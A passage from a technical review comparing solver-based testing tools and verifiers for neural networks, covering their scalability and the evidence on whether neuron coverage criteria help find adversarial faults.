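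The shortcut saves more in wider layers. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons form a million pairs, of which the shortcut keeps 10,000. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence, though, because the condition neuron's value might always be small. Even full coverage under the shortcut would leave 87% of the pairs in the 378-neuron network without tests of their own.

Convolutional networks have far more pairs of connected neurons. The larger of the two convolutional MNIST networks in the 2019 paper has 14,208 hidden neurons, and its layer sizes imply about 5.1 million connected pairs between the two convolutional layers. At one second per pair, testing them all would take 59 days. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of feature maps instead. The two layers have 20 and 40 feature maps, which makes 800 combinations, and the paper gives results for two.

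In 2018, Sun and colleagues also tested only some neurons for SSC and neuron boundary coverage, even on a machine with 24 cores and 125 GB of memory.

### The largest networks each tool analysed

Each tool's developers measured a different unit of work, so the times below show what was practical and don't rank the tools by speed.

| Tool | Largest network analysed with a solver | Unit of work | Time or limit |
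|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCheck, images | 30 hidden neurons, about 8,200 parameters | one or two pixels of one image | not reported |
| DeepCheck, text | 1,792 ReLU neurons, about 7,600 parameters | up to 17 words of one review | not reported |
| DeepConcolic, 2018 | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, sizes not given | one test suite | 12-hour limit |
| Linear programs for SSC, 2019 | 378 hidden neurons, about 84,000 parameters | one pair of neurons | 0.49–0.94 seconds |
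| DeepConcolic, 2021 | 26,916 neurons in ReLU layers | one iteration | up to 1 minute for feature coverage, 6 for feature-dependence |
| NeuroSPF | ten-layer convolutional MNIST network | one pixel of one image | 54 seconds |
| NNrepair | convolutional CIFAR-10 network | weight corrections for one label | 15–60 minutes to build the constraints, under 1 minute to solve them |
| PyCT | VGG16, 15 million parameters | one input value of one image | 15-minute limit |
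| PyFair | two joined copies of a fully connected network | one search for a fairness violation | 30-minute limit, but up to 7 hours on some networks |

The table leaves out the 890,000-parameter CIFAR-10 network that Usman and colleagues ran in NeuroSPF, because they measured only how long it took to classify images.

PyCT's result on VGG16 stands out because that network has about 180 times as many parameters as the largest one in the SSC timings. PyCT follows one run at a time, with a single unknown input value, and looks for a branch to reverse, so it doesn't have to cover all of VGG16. The filters in VGG16's first layer cover 3 by 3 pixels, so the unknown value reaches at most nine positions in each of 64 feature maps, or 576 of the layer's 65,536 neurons for a 32-by-32 image. The value affects more neurons in later layers, but much of the early computation uses ordinary numbers.

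PyCT failed on the film-review LSTM, which has only about 53,000 parameters. An LSTM carries its state from each word to the next, so an unknown in an early word can affect everything after it. The VGG16 experiment is also a year newer, so improvements to the tool may explain part of the difference. Even so, parameter count alone is a poor guide to what these tools can handle.

### Where gradients replaced the solver

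In their 2018 preprint, Gopinath and colleagues wrote that state-of-the-art networks had thousands of neurons, far more than the symbolic reasoning tools of the time could handle. In 2019, Sun and colleagues replaced the solver with gradient search for CIFAR-10 and VGG16, citing the difficulty of handling networks with millions of neurons.

VGG16 clearly fits that description. The standard version for ImageNet photographs has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons. A linear program reaching its last layers would need a variable for each neuron and about 15 billion weight terms, because every filter reuses its weights at each position in the image. The CIFAR-10 network is a less obvious case. It takes 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for MNIST, and its convolutional layers probably have many more neurons than the MNIST networks, but Sun and colleagues don't report trying a linear program on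 it.

Gradient search reduces the computation for each target but not the number of targets. Sun and colleagues still had to sample targets on VGG16. Their conditions could be arbitrary sets of neurons, which gave far more possible targets than single neurons would.

### Compared with specialised verifiers

Verifiers solve a harder problem than testing tools because each proof must cover every activation pattern in a region, not just one.

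This can be feasible because most patterns may not occur in a small region. The toy network has 64 possible patterns. Suppose each input may move by up to 0.1 from (0, 1), and B1 and B3 are the scores for labels 1 and 2. B2's sum is 17x₁ − 2x₂, which starts at −2 and can rise by at most 17 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.9, so B2 stays off. The same calculation shows that the other five neurons keep their states. In the one remaining pattern, label 2's score exceeds label 1's by 5x₂ − 20x₁, which is at least 2.5 throughout the region, so the region contains no adversarial example. If the inputs may move by 0.15, B2 can switch on, and there are two patterns to check.

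Larger networks have many neurons that could be either on or off. To handle them, verifiers calculate bounds that hold for every input in the region being checked. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifiers split the region or fix a neuron's state and calculate again. The difficulty therefore depends on the size of that region as well as the size of the network.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest between such tools. Seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. A tool gained ten points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero if it ran out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates its bounds on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT came second. It has the same general design as SMT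 solvers such as Z3, which DeepCheck used, but with a component built specifically for neural networks.

The benchmarks cover a wide range of network sizes. The acasxu benchmark consists of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, on which Reluplex was tested in 2017. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, which is fewer neurons than the largest network in the SSC timings has. The vggnet16 benchmark, at the large end, is named after the architecture for which Sun and colleagues used gradients. The standard ImageNet version of that architecture has about 138 million parameters. At least four of the seven tools entered the vggnet16 benchmark, but they didn't necessarily solve its problems.

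FocusBranch is more closely comparable to DeepCheck, because both deal with changes to a few pixels. DeepCheck searched a shortlist of pixel pairs along one path of a network with 30 hidden neurons. Each of FocusBranch's three-pixel proofs covers all 80 million sets of three pixels and every path on a network with 1,000 neurons.

Hardware and time limits also differ. The competition limited each benchmark to six hours in total and let each team choose a machine with up to 64 virtual processors or a graphics processor, while the SSC timings come from a laptop. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 2026, so verifiers may have improved since the 2025 results.

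A verifier's running time also grows with the number of targets, because each proof covers only one region. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 100 problems and a limit of 3.6 minutes each, which fits the cap on total running time. At that limit, checking the neighbourhoods of all 10,000 MNIST test images could take up to 25 days on one machine.

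## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Running a tool for hours to raise coverage is worthwhile only if the extra coverage exposes faults. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether it does for neuron coverage and similar criteria, with mostly negative results.

### The case for coverage

In ordinary software, a test can't reveal a bug in code it never runs, so a suite that runs more of the code has a better chance of finding bugs. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks, with active neurons in place of executed statements. If a hidden neuron stays off in every test, it passes only zeros to its outgoing weights, so the tests can't reveal a fault in those weights. The network could then fail on the first real input that switches the neuron on.

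Standard test sets can leave many neurons uncovered. Pei and colleagues found that the 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

The analogy is imperfect because a bug in a program usually sits in one place, while a network's mistakes come from the combined effect of many weights. A tester who runs the faulty code with a few different values will often notice the bug. But the neurons behind one wrong label also produce correct labels for thousands of other images, so switching each neuron on once may reveal little about where the network fails.

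### Do suites with more faults score higher?

Researchers in this field usually count an input as a fault if the network gets it wrong, and most of these inputs are adversarial examples. If coverage measured the quality of a test suite, suites with more of these inputs should have higher coverage.

Li and colleagues (2019) argued that coverage could be a misleading guide to finding faults. They found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs, according to Guo, Tao and colleagues' 2025 survey of 89 papers, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. Li and colleagues also concluded that high-coverage suites had found faults mainly because the tools that built them were searching for wrong labels as well. DeepXplore, for example, also tries to make several networks disagree, and Sun and colleagues' gradient search starts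 from an FGSM attack.

Suite size can also distort the comparison, since adding inputs can raise coverage. Yan and colleagues (2024) therefore compared suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Neuron-based coverage didn't follow the number of faults, but surprise coverage did. Surprise coverage scores each input by how much its neuron outputs differ from those on the training data, divides the range of scores into intervals, and counts the intervals that the suite reaches. Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than the neuron-based criteria did.

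Other results are less favourable to surprise coverage. Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) compared surprise coverage and neuron coverage with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a network and checks whether the test suite detects them. Mutation testing responded more strongly to errors than either coverage measure. Zhou and colleagues (2025) transformed images in ways that shouldn't affect the label and counted how often the predicted label changed. Some coverage measures correlated with this rate, but the correlations weren't stable across data sets, transformations and suite sizes.

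### Does aiming for coverage turn up more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a term to gradient attacks that rewards higher neuron coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, report that the term made the attacks worse at producing adversarial examples. If coverage were a useful guide to finding faults, the term should have improved the attacks.

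Yan and colleagues (2020) compared two complete methods and found that projected gradient descent (PGD) uncovered more faults than the fuzzer DeepHunter. DeepHunter changes images, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them, and keeps those that raise coverage as starting points for further changes. PGD starts from a small random change and repeats FGSM steps while staying within a distance limit.

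Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four data sets and nine networks. They added FGSM as a second gradient attack and two restricted versions of DeepHunter. One version was limited to changes that gradients can express, such as slightly different pixel values, and the other to changes such as rotation and blurring. The gradient attacks again found more faults. Neither study ran a solver-based tool, so the results are evidence against using coverage as a guide but don't show how well DeepConcolic's linear programs would have done.

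Testers who can label only a few of many unlabelled images can also choose them by the network's uncertainty instead of by coverage. Guo and colleagues describe two studies, by Ma and colleagues (2021) and Weiss and colleagues (2022), in which uncertainty measures were generally better than coverage for this purpose. However, Wang and colleagues found that one form of surprise coverage did better than both, so the best choice is still unclear.

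### Does retraining on high-coverage tests help?

Developers usually improve a network by adding the tests it failed to its training data, rather than by correcting a bug as they would in a program. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage predicts this improvement. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from a different attack, which gave them 100 networks in total.

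For each network, they measured eight coverage criteria on the standard test images and estimated robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input can move before its label might change, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the output can change, so lower is better. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours, about two-thirds of them spent computing these and other measures.

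The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Neuron coverage and the CLEVER score had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score in nearly two-thirds of pairs. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for the share of neurons that tests push above their highest value seen in training.

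All the networks for a data set received the same test images, so the results compare networks rather than test suites and can't show whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults. One of the robustness measures is also crude, because it multiplies the worst-case constants of the layers. For the toy network these constants are 5 and 14, so their product is 70, but the steepest slope on any path is 24.

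Dong and colleagues also tested the claim more directly by comparing how much the adversarial examples raised the test set's coverage with how much retraining improved robustness. The two were unrelated for almost every criterion. The exception was top-k neuron coverage, the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. On CIFAR-10, larger increases in this coverage went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score. The researchers suggest that retraining may not repair a network the way a bug fix repairs a program, because it can produce a substantially different network. They also found that some correlations reversed for the GoogLeNet family, so the results may depend on the architecture.

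Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage more directly. They split the tests from coverage-driven generation into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. The resulting networks did not differ significantly in quality. This is the strongest evidence here that the coverage gain itself adds little.

### Why coverage and faults can diverge

Dong and colleagues cite the finding that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, not concentrated in the parts that ordinary tests miss. An ordinary image can therefore cover a neuron or a range of values while adversarial examples in the same range go undiscovered. DeepCheck's same-path attacks are the extreme case, because they change the label without switching any neuron on or off.

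Weak criteria also saturate quickly. The experiments with digit labels showed that a few hundred images can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, after which the measure can't distinguish a good suite from a poor one or guide a search further. A stricter definition of an active neuron leaves more room for coverage to rise, as the much lower figures from Pei and colleagues suggest, but the remaining targets aren't necessarily more likely to expose faults.

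Results from Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that raising coverage can also make the generated images look less natural and the network's predictions on them less varied. They measured variety on a scale from 0, when every prediction is the same label, to 1, when all labels are equally common. Predictions split evenly between two of ten labels would score about 0.3.

Unnatural images matter because the oracle assumes that a changed image keeps its original label. According to Guo and colleagues, Riccio and colleagues (2023) found that test generators often produce valid images but fail to preserve the correct label. The oracle may then report a fault when the network is correct. Dola and colleagues' check rejected every DeepConcolic test as unlike the training data, which raises a similar concern about this solver-based tool.

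### Replies from supporters

One reply is that neuron coverage was too weak. In 2019, Sun and colleagues argued for criteria that are harder to satisfy but still practical to compute. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes their MC/DC-style criteria as the state of the art in structural coverage.

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, object that existing criteria count neurons without asking how much they affect the decision. Their own criterion works as follows:

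1. For each training input, distribute the output score backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution.
2. Add up the shares over all the inputs and keep the most important neurons.
3. Group the values that each of these neurons takes into clusters.
4. Measure the share of all possible combinations of clusters that the test suite reaches.

In the toy network at (0, 1), A1 and A3 both output 1, so neuron coverage treats them alike. But distributing B3's score of 8 gives A1 a share of −1 and A3 a share of 9.

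This criterion is much harder to saturate. Ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049 combinations, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most 17% of them. Gerasimou and colleagues support the criterion by showing that coverage differs between the original test set and adversarial examples. This shows that adversarial examples can affect coverage, but not whether seeking coverage leads to adversarial examples, which is what a tester needs to know.

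Supporters also argue that coverage measures the variety of a test suite. Yan and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in suites of equal size, where neuron coverage rose with the number of labels represented, especially when there were few labels. Surprise coverage, which had followed the number of faults, was only weakly related to variety. A tester who wants a suite that is varied and finds many faults may therefore need more than one measure.

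A third argument concerns safety certification. Gerasimou and colleagues point out that the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires statement coverage for components at its lowest integrity level and MC/DC at its highest. Sun and colleagues likewise want tests that can support a safety argument. Usman and colleagues' tool, DNNCov, reports several kinds of coverage to help testers judge whether they have tested a network enough.

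High coverage is weak evidence that a neural network is safe. An image classifier, unlike flight software, has no written requirements that define the right answers, and the independent studies give little reason to expect that a network with high coverage has fewer faults left to find. A coverage report can still have some value, because a neuron that no test has activated may point to a gap in the testing.

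### The verdict of the 2025 survey

Guo and colleagues conclude that increasing structural coverage doesn't necessarily help detect errors, and they seriously doubt that it reliably measures whether testing is adequate. They recommend replacing purely structural targets with criteria tied to what a tester wants to find, such as parts of the network that are sensitive to small input changes, or inputs on which the network has low confidence.

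They nevertheless call coverage-guided testing "a cornerstone of quality assurance" in their conclusion. The evidence in their survey doesn't justify that description. Of the test-generation papers they tabulate, 36 count the tests or errors a tool produced, but only eight measure how much coverage guidance contributed. They acknowledge that its effect needs more study.

They also criticise concolic testing's focus on neuron activations as shallow and question whether its symbolic encodings can scale to large models. They suggest encoding broader structure or the meaning of what a network has learned. DeepConcolic's feature-based criteria from 2021 were a step in this direction, although the published experiments don't show that these criteria found more faults.

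The evidence against coverage doesn't apply equally to every symbolic tool. It applies directly to DeepConcolic, which uses coverage to choose its targets. DeepCheck, NeuroSPF and PyCT also use a solver, but they can find faults without a coverage target. DeepCheck, for example, uses its solver to look for an input that the network mislabels. The weakness is in the choice of target, so a tester can keep the solver and change the target.

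### Do these tools find what gradient attacks miss?

A method that finds fewer faults overall could still be useful if it found different ones. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that fuzzing finds different faults from gradient attacks. Networks they retrained on adversarial examples from gradient attacks still failed on DeepHunter's tests, and retraining on DeepHunter's tests didn't repair the faults that gradient attacks had found.

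Yan and colleagues (2020) had attributed this to rotation, blurring and other changes that gradient attacks can't make. But Yang and colleagues found the same result when they limited DeepHunter to changes that gradient attacks can make. The two methods therefore seem to find different faults even with similar kinds of changes, but this doesn't show that coverage is responsible, because random mutation could explain it just as well.

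For the symbolic tools, a fair test would give a solver and a strong gradient attack the same images, distance limit and running time, and count the adversarial examples that only one of them found. No such comparison turned up for DeepCheck, DeepConcolic, NeuroSPF or PyCT, and none of the 19 empirical studies listed by Guo and colleagues focuses on concolic testing. The closest experiments leave the question open:

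| Tool | Compared with | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCheck | FGSM | one image, and the methods limit different kinds of change |
| DeepConcolic | DeepXplore, DLFuzz | the comparisons focus on coverage and the validity of the tests |
| PyCT on Transformers | differential evolution | this attack doesn't use gradients |

The toy network shows that a solver sometimes has no advantage over FGSM. Let B1 and B3 again give the scores for labels 1 and 2 after their ReLUs. At (0, 1), the network assigns label 2, and FGSM raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount. The label changes once that amount exceeds 0.2, and a solver can't do better because no smaller L∞ change would alter the label.

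FGSM fails to find an adversarial example at (0, −1), although one exists at a distance of just over 25/37 (about 0.676). B1 is off at this point, so its gradient is zero, and B3's score depends only on x₂. FGSM therefore raises x₂ and leaves x₁ at 0, and no step size changes the prediction to label 1.

DeepConcolic's method gets close to the adversarial example. Without a distance limit, its linear program first switches A1 on at (0.2, −0.8), then B1 at (0.667, −0.333). The second test is 0.667 from the original input, less than 0.01 short of the adversarial example. But B1's value is only zero there, while B3's is 0.333, so the label is still 2. The search then stops because it has reached its coverage target. A DeepCheck-style query for label 1 on the new path, with both inputs unknown, would find an input with that label.

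PGD could also find this example, because its random start can move x₁ away from 0. With a distance limit of 0.7, uniformly random starts and small enough steps, PGD would succeed from about 45% of starts, so a few restarts would probably be enough. Comparing a solver with FGSM alone would therefore overstate the solver's advantage.
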